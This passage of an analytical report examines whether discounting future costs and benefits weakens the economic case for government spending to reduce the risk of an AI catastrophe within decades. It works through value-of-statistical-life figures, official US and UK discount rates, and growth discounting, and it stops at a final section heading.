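# Whether discounting matters for AI risk if catastrophe could arrive within decades

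## The argument and the terms it uses

Discounting is the practice of counting a future cost or benefit for less than the same one today. Economists use it in almost every long-range calculation, and governments routinely apply it in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with the money value of its benefits. Governments can pay today for measures such as safety research or stricter testing of new artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that might come in 10, 20 or 30 years. Because the benefit comes later, discounting makes it look smaller relative to the cost.

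Many people conclude that discounting weakens the case for spending on AI safety. A common reply is that discounting can reduce the stakes only to a limited extent, because a catastrophe within decades would kill people who are alive today, and that the debate should be about how probable the catastrophe is.

In this report, an AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced AI that either kills most or all people or permanently removes human control over the future. The calculations below cover only deaths, because governments have a standard way to put a money value on deaths but no standard way to value a future in which people survive without control of it.

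### What the payment buys

The expected benefit of paying is a product of three terms:

expected benefit = Δp × V × D

Δp is how much the spending reduces the probability of catastrophe. It is easy to confuse with the probability itself. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of an early book on catastrophic risk, points out that if no available measure can lower a risk, the right amount to spend on lowering it is zero, however terrible the risk.

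V is the money value of what would be lost. For deaths, agencies build it from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the sum that many people together would pay for small cuts in risk that save one life on average. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways of estimating the VSL. Analysts can ask people what they would pay, or they can look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

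All of these figures come from small risks, and it is not obvious how well they apply to larger ones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, and many people could not pay it. Parson notes that in consistent models of choice under risk, the value of life is constant only below some level of risk, typically around 1 in 1,000. A 1% risk is ten times that. So the VSL is more reliable when Δp is small, and a single programme could plausibly deliver a reduction of that size.

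D is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a future benefit keeps after discounting. With a yearly discount rate r and a wait of t years,

D = 1 / (1 + r)^t

Shulman and Thornley give 7% as the highest discount rate the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use, and 2% as the lower of the Environmental Protection Agency's two rates. A benefit ten years away keeps 51% of its value at a 7% rate and 82% at a 2% rate.

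In an invented country of 10 million people with a VSL of $10 million, V is $100 trillion for a catastrophe in ten years that would kill everyone. A programme that cuts the probability of that catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is worth $10 billion before discounting, $8.2 billion at a 2% discount rate and $5.1 billion at 7%. If the programme costs $8 billion, its benefits exceed its cost at 2% but not at 7%.

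But the same programme would pass easily at both rates if the cut in probability were 1 in 1,000, and fail at both if it were 1 in 100,000. The break-even probability is the cut at which benefits equal costs. For the $8 billion programme, it is a little under 1 in 10,000 at 2% and about 1.6 in 10,000 at 7%. Anyone whose estimate of Δp lies well outside that narrow range can ignore the disagreement over discount rates, at least for a loss ten years off.

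### Why a later benefit counts for less

The rate r can come from two different judgments. One is pure time preference, written ρ, which means counting wellbeing for less only because it comes later. At 1% a year, a happy year lived 30 years from now counts for about 0.74 of a happy year lived now, although the person living it is no less happy. Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether ρ should be above zero, and Alexandrie and Eden cite three surveys of the arguments in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*.

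Growth discounting gives less weight to future money because people will be richer. The discount rate is ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so if η is 1, an extra dollar then does half as much good as one today.

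The Ramsey formula, which bears the name of the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds the two:

r = ρ + ηg

The sum ρ + ηg comes from combining two reductions in the value of a future dollar. After t years of growth, consumption is (1 + g)^t times its present level, and the value of an extra dollar has fallen to (1 + g)^(−ηt) of what it was. Pure time preference multiplies this by (1 + ρ)^(−t). For small rates, the product is very close to discounting at ρ + ηg. If ρ is 1%, η is 1 and g is 2%, then r is 3%. Raising η to 2 raises r to 5%, without any change in how much anyone cares about the future as such.

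Governments sometimes derive their discount rates another way. According to Shulman and Thornley, the official rationale in the United States combines people's pure time preference with opportunity cost, the return that a dollar spent on one government project could have earned elsewhere. Two agencies can therefore use the same 3% rate in their guidance but mean different things by it. The distinction matters somewhat for AI because ηg concerns the value of extra dollars, and a catastrophe that kills people causes much more than financial loss.

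### The premises

Set out in steps, the reply to the discounting objection runs like this:

1. An AI catastrophe could come within decades.
2. Over decades, discounting removes only a modest part of the value of preventing it.
3. The lives of people now alive are enough to justify large spending.
4. So disputes over discount rates do not decide whether to act.
5. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ far more than discount factors do.
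6. So the real barrier to action is doubt about the probability.

Strictly, 4 and 6 are conclusions, but it is convenient to call all six premises.

Premise 1 relies on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Metaculus (July 2026), a public forecasting site, listed October 2032 as its community's forecast for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. Those forecasts used a more demanding test (AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation) and were conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. All of these dates fall within 30 years, but they are dates for a capability, and a catastrophe might follow soon after, much later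 or never.

Premise 2 depends on the word "modest". Discounting at 7% removes about half of the value over ten years and about 87% over thirty, and few people would call a loss of 87% modest. The premise is safest at low rates or over short waits.

Premise 3 makes this a present-generation case, a case for reducing AI risk that counts only people now alive. The better-known alternative appeals to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, including whether future people exist at all, are a key moral priority. Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why a democratic government should not base its policy on the longtermist argument. First, many voters reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Second, anyone who accepts that premise would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk. Counting only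 the living avoids both problems. It also makes discounting matter less, because any ordinary discount rate removes nearly all the value of a future that runs for thousands of years, but not nearly all the value of lives lost in 2040.

Premise 4 follows from the first three only if there is something effective to spend money on, which again depends on Δp. It also covers only whether to act, and leaves open how much to spend and when to build the dangerous technology.

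Premise 5 can be assessed by comparing ratios. Over ten years, moving from a 7% discount rate to a 2% rate multiplies the benefit by about 1.6. If one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, but they agree on the share of the risk a programme would remove, their estimates of Δp differ by a factor of 100. Informed people may not differ this much. The estimates that Shulman and Thornley collect are close together, so a spread of one or two orders of magnitude would have to come from people not on their list. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, Joseph Carlsmith puts it above 10% by 2070, and the median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% probability to human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment.

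Premise 6 is the weakest inference of the six because it moves from the numbers in premise 5 to a claim about what holds people back. A minister could accept that the risk is 5% and, for some other reason, still refuse to pay to reduce it. Premise 6 therefore needs evidence about actual policymakers, which calculations with discount factors cannot provide.

### Where the argument came from

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge, made an early version of the cost-benefit case in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). As Parson describes it, Posner divided what governments spend on a risk by the loss if it happened, and read the result as the probability that the spending implies. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life, so the spending made sense only if the yearly chance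 was about 1 in 800 million. The actual estimate was about 1 in 250,000. Parson found the conclusion persuasive but the method rough, because it compares total spending with total risk rather than estimating what the next dollar would achieve. Posner also briefly sketched alternatives to conventional discounting but did not go on to use them. He did not accept premise 1, and set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance before they became a real threat.

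Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, based the main case on the value of all future human lives, as longtermists do. But Matheny also made a narrower point, in a sentence that appears in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), that ordinary VSL figures would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. Around the same time, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman was working on climate catastrophe and came close to premise 5. Weitzman argued that when nobody can put a firm upper limit on the damage, the small chance of an extreme outcome, together with a high VSL, can outweigh the effect of discounting.

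The version of the argument aimed at AI draws most on a short post by the essayist Scott Alexander, *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). Alexander took a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and concluded that unaligned AI might kill readers under about 50 along with everyone they knew. He therefore questioned the need to begin by asking people to care about the year 30,000. Alexander did think that longtermism and concern for people alive now could favour different choices. If only living people count and poverty is a tenth as bad as death, lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain is worth the same as a 1% chance of preventing a war that kills ten billion. A longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander had to invent this case to produce the disagreement, and thought such cases rarely come up. The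 practical advantage of talking about near-term death was that it directed objections to the question that most needed settling, whether there really is a high chance of everyone dying soon, which is an early form of premise 6. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a newsletter post from the same year, also held that the case for curbing existential risk doesn't need any large philosophical ideas.

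The philosopher William MacAskill, replying under Alexander's post, agreed that catastrophic risk would deserve far more effort even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he worried that this agreement is fragile. If AI progress slows and forecasts change, premise 1 may no longer hold, and people who joined because of the near-term danger will lose their reason to stay. People who care only about the present generation may also decide that AI's benefits to people alive today outweigh a risk they think is small, and push to build it faster.

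Jones (2023), a working paper on growth and existential risk, asked under what conditions a society should continue developing AI or stop. Shulman and Thornley calculated that a package of measures against AI, pandemic and nuclear catastrophe would save American lives worth more than the package's cost, even at a 7% discount rate. Jones's 2025 paper found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety can be justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even with no weight on future generations.

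## How much discounting shrinks a loss that comes within decades

Premise 2 is that discounting over decades removes only a modest part of the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. The table gives the discount factor for four discount rates and five time spans.

| Yearly discount rate | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
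| 2% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 3% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 7% | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

Discounting that cuts a loss by more than half is hard to call modest. By that standard, premise 2 holds for about 70 years at a discount rate of 1%, 35 years at 2%, 23 years at 3% and 10 years at 7%.

How much the discount rate matters to someone therefore depends partly on when they expect the relevant AI to arrive. Suppose catastrophe followed immediately. If the AI arrived in October 2032, the Metaculus date, the loss would be six years away, and even a 7% rate would leave two-thirds of its value. If the AI arrived in 2050, the expert median, the loss would be 24 years away, and a 7% rate would leave a fifth of its value, while a 2% rate would leave more than three-fifths.

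The table somewhat overstates the effect of discounting, because each column assumes the catastrophe would come at the end of the period, although it could come sooner. If the catastrophe that a programme averts were equally likely to fall in any of the next 30 years, the benefit would keep 41% of its value at 7% and 75% at 2%. The benefit at 2% would then be 1.8 times the benefit at 7%, compared with 4.2 times if the catastrophe could come only in year 30. For someone who thinks AI cannot become that dangerous before the late 2040s, this correction makes little difference, and the 20-year and 30-year columns apply as they stand.

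### The rates governments prescribe

The 7% in the bottom row comes from Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on how federal agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the 2003 version has two rates, 7% for investment and 3% for consumption. The 7% rate applies when a rule's costs come out of business investment, and it estimates the pre-tax return given up. The 3% rate applies when the costs come out of household spending. It estimates how much extra people want later in exchange for giving something up now, using the interest on government bonds in 2003 as a rough guide.

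In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a single default of 2%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell described the method as almost identical to the one used for the 3% rate in 2003, with newer data. According to OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), ten-year Treasury bonds had yielded about 1.7% a year above inflation over the three decades to 2022, and OMB added 0.3 points to allow for a different inflation index. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the April draft used 1.7% and the final version in November used 2%.

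The 2% rate lasted 15 months. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new circular and bring back the old one (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so on 12 February 2025, and its list of memoranda showed no replacement as of early July 2026. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, confirms in *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* that agencies must again use both 3% and 7%.

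Circular A-4 covers regulations. Government spending on safety research would fall under a companion document, Circular A-94. Its 2023 version added 1.1 percentage points for risk to the 2% rate above, giving 3.1%. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked that version too and restored the one from 1992, which has a standard rate of 7%. OMB also publishes new discount rates every year, but these don't apply here because OMB (2026) restricts them to narrower uses, such as deciding whether to lease or buy, and excludes both regulatory analysis and the cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

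On paper, US agencies would discount the effects of an AI safety regulation at 3% and 7%, and those of a spending programme at 7%, though they may not test AI rules this way in practice. A higher rate nearly always counts against such measures because, according to OIRA, the benefits of a single rule never arrive substantially before its costs. Raising the rate therefore shrinks the benefits at least as much as the costs. The benefits of preventing a catastrophe can arrive decades after the costs.

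Britain's rate is lower, and the government publishes its ingredients. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, the UK's guide to judging public projects, builds up a rate of 3.5% from three parts:

- 0.5% for pure time preference
- 1% for "catastrophic risk", an allowance for unpredictable events that project appraisals normally leave out
- 2% for growth, from η = 1 and g = 2%

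(The Treasury uses ρ for the first two parts together, but here ρ still means pure time preference alone.) At 3.5%, a benefit ten years away counts for 71% of its full value, and one thirty years away counts for 36%.

The rate falls to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75, because nobody knows what the right inputs to the rate will be that far ahead. A benefit a century away therefore keeps about 5% of its value, compared with 3% if the rate had stayed at 3.5%. But the decline makes no difference to a catastrophe in the next 30 years, so it adds little to the present-generation case.

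The Treasury's separate rate for effects on health and life makes a much bigger difference. This rate is 1.5% and leaves out the growth part, on the grounds that higher incomes do not reduce the good that an extra year of life does a person. At that rate, a life saved in 30 years keeps 64% of its value. By the more-than-half standard, premise 2 is true in Britain for deaths from an AI catastrophe less than about 49 years away.

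Two-thirds of that 1.5% is an allowance for catastrophe, which is odd to apply when valuing the prevention of one. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) found that the allowance mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". It recommended treating these separately.

Their review, which the Treasury commissioned, proposed a standard rate of 3%, made up of 2% for a safe benefit and 1% for ordinary project risk. They proposed 1.5% for projects that act as insurance for society by paying off mainly in disasters, when people are poorer and extra resources do more good. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. AI safety is not among them, though it looks like a reasonable candidate, and a department would have to persuade the Treasury to grant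 the lower rate. The proposals are not government policy, and the Treasury's guidance page gives 3.5% for the first 30 years.

The British review and the American revision of 2023 both arrive at about 2% for a safe benefit and add about one percentage point for the risk of an ordinary public project. Freeman and Groom also estimated the risk addition from market returns, the approach closest to the one behind the American 7%, and got 1.9 points, for a total of about 4%. These are British figures and do not refute the American rate, but they suggest that 7% is well above the rate that recent official work would support for an AI catastrophe.

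### A package of measures at the highest rate

Shulman and Thornley use that rate anyway, to show that their conclusion still holds. They start with Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI over the next 100 years and add his estimates of 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% per decade.

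They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population is below 9 billion, so with a 1.85% chance of a catastrophe per decade, an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9 of 1.85%. After a small deduction for people who will die of something else first, the risk is about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

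This 1% makes the risk look large enough to be worth reducing, but the benefit calculation uses only Δp, which they put at 0.1 percentage points over the decade. From there the steps are:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 5/9 of that, about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
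4. If the benefit arrives after ten years, dividing by 1.07^10 reduces it to $646 billion.

They put the cost at less than $400 billion, so the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost even at 7%.

Several of these choices probably make the package look worse than it is. Shulman and Thornley charge the whole cost at the start, delay the whole benefit to the end of the decade, and leave out deaths abroad and any catastrophe that kills fewer than 5 billion people. About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. When they count only those people, the benefit falls to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

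However, the package is mostly about pandemics. Its itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, before generous rounding up. That includes about $176 billion for ten years of biodefence spending and another $122 billion for a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, about 3% of the itemised total, and measures against nuclear war get about the same. A favourable result for the package could therefore be due mainly to biodefence.

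The 0.1-point cut is also an assumption. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that they don't have room in their chapter to defend it fully. Instead, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that vary in the ways we are uncertain about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, and call this a low bar. It may well be, but the thought experiment only restates the probability as a frequency, without giving a separate reason to believe it. At a 7% discount rate, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so the assumed cut can be too high by only about 0.04 points before the costs exceed the benefits.

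The assumed cut of 0.1 points is about 5% of the 1.85% risk, but over 90% of the $400 billion goes to pandemics. Ord's estimate of 3% per century for pandemics works out at about 0.3 points per decade, so biodefence would have to remove a third of the pandemic risk to deliver the whole cut. Shulman and Thornley's own best estimate is a cut of 0.5 points, which is more than the entire pandemic risk. On these figures, a good part of the benefit would have to come from the $20 billion for AI and nuclear weapons.

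This comparison could be off in either direction. Ord's 3% counts only pandemics from which humanity never recovers, and Shulman and Thornley think a pandemic that kills 5 billion people is more likely than one of those. But they also concede that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away. In that case, there is less risk to remove this decade, and the same measures would reduce it by less.

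For biodefence, they also make an argument that doesn't depend on the 0.1-point figure. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics of about that size have come roughly once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. The same argument can't be made for AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency.

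But the AI part is also cheap, which is another reason it can stand on its own. Shulman and Thornley don't calculate its break-even point, but their figures are enough to do so. At a 7% discount rate, spending $10 billion now to prevent a catastrophe in ten years breaks even if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. Nobody has shown that it would. Still, this test is far easier than the one the whole package has to pass, and it leaves much more room for error about both the risk reduction and the discount rate.

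### How late the catastrophe can come

Shulman and Thornley stop at ten years. Their figures can also show how long the wait could be before the package no longer pays, although the dates that follow are an extension of their work and do not appear in it. Hold the cost, the VSL and the number of lives fixed, and find the number of years t at which $1.27 trillion has shrunk to $400 billion:

t = ln(1,270 / 400) / ln(1 + r)

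With their preferred cut of 0.5 points, the starting value is five times as large.

| Yearly discount rate | Break-even wait, 0.1-point cut | Break-even wait, 0.5-point cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | about 58 years | about 140 years |
| 3% | about 39 years | about 94 years |
| 7% | about 17 years | about 41 years |

If a catastrophe is 25 years away and the package cuts its risk by 0.1 points, the package is worth buying at a 3% discount rate but not at 7%. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, it is worth buying at both rates. So premise 2 does not hold for every catastrophe within decades, and whether that matters depends on how far the benefit exceeds the cost before discounting. The 0.1-point package's benefits start at only about three times its cost, and 17 years of discounting at 7% cancels that advantage.

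The $10 billion for AI alone starts with a much larger margin, if it achieves anything near the cuts in risk above. At a 7% discount rate, moving the catastrophe from 10 years away to 30 raises the cut in risk needed to break even from about 1 in 65,000 to about 1 in 17,000. That is nearly four times as large, but still less than 1% of a 1% risk.

If the benefit counts only people alive today, the catastrophe must come sooner for the whole package to break even. Starting from the 80% share and discounting at 7%, the limit is under 14 years. Even that is slightly too long, because the share falls as the catastrophe moves later, when today's adults are older and more of the people at risk were born after today. The share would fall even without discounting.

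Discounting shrinks a loss less when the risk is spread evenly over a period than when the catastrophe comes at the period's midpoint. At a 7% discount rate, the package would break even with the 0.1-point cut in risk spread evenly over about the next 43 years, compared with 17 years for a catastrophe at one known date. A forecaster with a wide range of dates should therefore not treat the result for their median date as final, because the early years carry more weight than the late ones and the median doesn't reflect that.

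These waits are approximate because the inputs would change over time. The package covers ten years of measures, and protective equipment bought in 2026 may be useless in 2043. Safety research might stay useful for longer, or it might apply only to today's kinds of AI system. The VSL would also probably rise with incomes, which would lengthen every wait in the table.

### What the value of a statistical life already discounts

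Those calculations discount each life once, for the years before the catastrophe. Perhaps they should also discount the years within each life. A child who survives a catastrophe in 2036 might live until 2110, and most of those years would come well after 2036.

A value of a statistical life (VSL) needs no further discounting for the years lost after a death, because people have already discounted those years in deciding how much to pay for safety. A VSL is based on what people pay to lower their risk of dying this year, and someone who dies this year loses every later year too. If they care less about being alive at 75 than about being alive next year, they will pay less for safety, and the VSL will be lower. The VSL is therefore already a discounted total, as of the date of the possible death.

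Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, discounts her own future years at 3%, and has a VSL of $10 million. Those 40 years are worth about as much to her as 23 undiscounted ones, so she values an undiscounted year at about $433,000. An analyst who doesn't realise this might divide $10 million by 40 to get $250,000 a year, then discount each year at 3%, for a total of $5.8 million. That is $4.2 million less than the loss implied by her own choices, because the analyst has discounted the same years twice.

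If the catastrophe is ten years away, the analyst should discount the $10 million over those ten years only, which at 3% gives $7.4 million. Double counting would give $4.3 million, about the same as if the catastrophe were 28 years away. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation correctly applies its 7% rate only to the ten-year delay.

The rule changes when an analyst prices each year of life, as health services often do. That price doesn't account for how far off the year is, so anyone who discounts at all has to discount the later years too. Shulman and Thornley try this method as a check in a footnote. They price a year in good health at $100,000, count about 14.6 billion American life-years, and get a benefit of $412 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%, just above the cost.

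But they discount only the first ten years there too, which is not enough when the benefit is counted in life-years. The life-years come to about 44 per American. If each person had exactly that many left, discounting every one of those years would reduce the benefit to roughly $130 billion at 7% and $330 billion at 3%. The package would then cost more than it is worth at either rate, even with the catastrophe only ten years away. The main calculation avoids this problem only because a $7 million VSL values the same lives much more highly than $100,000 a year does.

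## Growth discounting when the loss is lives rather than money

The calculations so far have used fixed discount rates, but the Ramsey formula ties the rate to economic growth, and AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe might also make the economy grow very fast. Growth discounting could therefore be large even over a wait as short as ten years. Pure time preference, with ρ at 1%, would remove only about a tenth of a benefit's value in that time, however fast the economy grew.

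Suppose ρ is 1% and η is 2. At 2% growth the discount rate is 5%, and a benefit ten years away keeps 0.61 of its value. At 10% growth, the figure Jones used for AI-driven growth in an earlier paper, the discount rate is 21% and the benefit keeps 0.12 of its value. These factors use continuous compounding, e^(−rt), which simplifies the algebra below but gives somewhat lower figures than 1/(1 + r)^t when r is large. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that output in a fully automated economy might grow almost as fast as computing power, whose growth they put at 20–30% a year. At 20% growth the discount rate would be 41%, and the benefit would keep less than 0.02 of its value.

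So people who expect powerful AI soon seem to have the strongest reason to discount its dangers. If that were right, premise 2 would fail for many of the people who worry most about AI.

### Why the growth term cancels

In the standard economic model, growth is a reason to discount future losses of money but not future deaths. An extra dollar does less good in a richer future, but richer people will also pay more to stay alive, and these two effects cancel.

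Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life with consumption c, where being dead counts as zero. Let u'(c) be the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption that year. Consumption is c_0 today and c_t in t years.

1. Price the year of life in the money of its own date. The year provides u(c_t) of wellbeing and an extra dollar provides u'(c_t), so the year is worth u(c_t)/u'(c_t) dollars. If the year provides 100 units of wellbeing and an extra dollar provides 0.0004 units, the year is worth $250,000.
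2. Convert that sum into today's money. A dollar at date t is worth e^(−ρt) × u'(c_t)/u'(c_0) dollars today. The factor e^(−ρt) is pure time preference. The ratio u'(c_t)/u'(c_0) compares the good that an extra dollar does then with the good it does now. This ratio is the growth term, and with a constant η it equals e^(−ηgt).
3. Multiply the two:

[u(c_t)/u'(c_t)] × [e^(−ρt) × u'(c_t)/u'(c_0)] = e^(−ρt) × u(c_t)/u'(c_0)

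Step 1 divides by u'(c_t) and step 2 multiplies by it, so u'(c_t) cancels. This leaves the wellbeing in the lost year, discounted only for pure time preference. Dividing by u'(c_0) converts that wellbeing into money, using the value of an extra dollar to people today because they are the ones paying.

For example, suppose people consume $50,000 a year and value a year of life at five times that, with ρ and η as before.

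| | Today | In 10 years, 2% growth | In 10 years, 10% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly consumption | $50,000 | $61,000 | $136,000 |
| Value of a life-year in money of that date | $250,000 | $386,000 | $2.08 million |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Value of a life-year in today's money | $250,000 | $234,000 | $255,000 |

Fast growth makes the discount factor about 80% smaller, but the life-year ends up worth slightly more than under ordinary growth, because a year of richer life is a little better. That gain is limited because, when η is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption rises. In this example, the ceiling is 20% above today's level.

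The same cancellation applies to every year a person would have lived, so it applies to whole lives. Jones values lives this way in the paper on AI spending. He divides future lifetime wellbeing by the value of an extra dollar today and discounts at about 1% a year, with no growth term. His baseline leaves out anything that AI-driven growth would add to the value of a life. Growiec and Prettner also discount wellbeing at ρ alone, and try values from 0.2% to 5%.

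Toby Ord reaches the same conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020) without converting anything into money. He argues that growth discounting applies to money but not to wellbeing, and that richer people would, if anything, have more to lose from ruin. He therefore sets ηg to zero.

### How agencies raise the value of a life

US agencies don't calculate u(c_t). They start from today's VSL, raise it as incomes grow, and then discount the result. The size of the increase depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is ε, the VSL grows at εg a year, and a life saved later loses value at a yearly rate of

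ρ + ηg − εg = ρ + (η − ε)g

The growth term disappears only if ε is at least as large as η. In the example above, ε starts at about 2.2, slightly more than η, because growth makes life better as well as making money less valuable. Agencies use lower values of ε.

The Department of Transportation uses an income elasticity of 1 for the value of a statistical life (VSL) and gives its reasons in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). It had earlier used 0.55, based on a review that put the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.6. Later studies found 1.44 and 1.5 to 1.6, and theoretical work also pointed to a figure above 1. The department chose 1.0 as a moderate figure. It was unsure whether differences between richer and poorer workers at one time show what happens when everyone gets richer. It still uses this method, and its VSL for 2025 is $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance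 on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026).

The Department of Health and Human Services also uses an income elasticity of 1. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* assumes that real earnings will grow by 1.117% a year, so the department's central VSL rises from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. Discounted back to 2026, the 2035 figure is worth $12.0 million at 3% and $8.5 million at 7%. A life saved nine years later thus keeps 85% of its value at the lower rate and 60% at the higher, compared with 77% and 54% without the income adjustment.

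The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows for less. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0, and tells analysts to discount future cuts in risk at the same rates as other benefits. The elasticity no longer matters for fine particles and ozone, because in January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing them until further notice. It considered the estimates too uncertain (KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026)). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that this decision departs from the agency's guidelines.

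The next table shows how much discounting each elasticity leaves in the running example, where ρ is 1% and η is 2.

| Income elasticity of the VSL | Yearly rate left, 2% growth | 10-year factor | Yearly rate left, 10% growth | 10-year factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no adjustment) | 5% | 0.61 | 21% | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 4.2% | 0.66 | 17% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.74 | 11% | 0.33 |
| 1.44 | 2.1% | 0.81 | 6.6% | 0.52 |
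| 2 | 1% | 0.90 | 1% | 0.90 |

With the usual elasticity of 1, the cancellation is only partial, and fast growth still removes two-thirds of a life's value over ten years. This could change the result for Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package. If growth is 10% and the catastrophe would come in ten years, the package's $1.27 trillion of benefits fall to $1.15 trillion with full cancellation, still well above its cost. They fall to $423 billion with an elasticity of 1, barely above the cost, and to $156 billion with no income adjustment, well below it.

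The $10 billion for AI alone is much less sensitive to the income adjustment. Without it, the spending breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 16,000, which is still less than 1% of a 1% risk.

An elasticity of 1 is hard to defend alongside an η of 2. In the standard model, as long as life is better than death, the value of a life-year must rise at least as fast as the value of an extra dollar falls. So if the true elasticity is 1, η should be at most 1. At 10% growth, the discount rate would then be at most 11%, and subtracting VSL growth of 10% a year would leave a net rate of 1% or less. The British Treasury, which uses an η of 1, gets the same result by leaving growth out of its rate for health and life.

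However, the evidence doesn't fit the model well. Growiec and Prettner say that most estimates of people's risk aversion, which plays the role of η in their model, are above 1. But *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 in other countries. A defender of the agencies could say that these figures reflect what people pay for safety and should take precedence over the model. That reply would be stronger if the figures came from following the same people as they got richer. The department's doubt about comparing richer and poorer workers applies to low estimates as much as to high ones.

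Today's official US discount rates of 3% and 7% don't rise with forecasts of AI-driven growth, so no agency would now discount at 21%. But the problem could appear if the White House re-estimated those rates during a boom while the VSL lagged. The Department of Transportation updates the VSL using median weekly earnings, not income from other sources. Growiec and Prettner expect that people in a fully automated economy would keep jobs only while they cost less than machines. Earnings could then stagnate while output and interest rates rose sharply, and the department would discount deaths more heavily without raising the VSL.

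### Whether the formula can handle extinction

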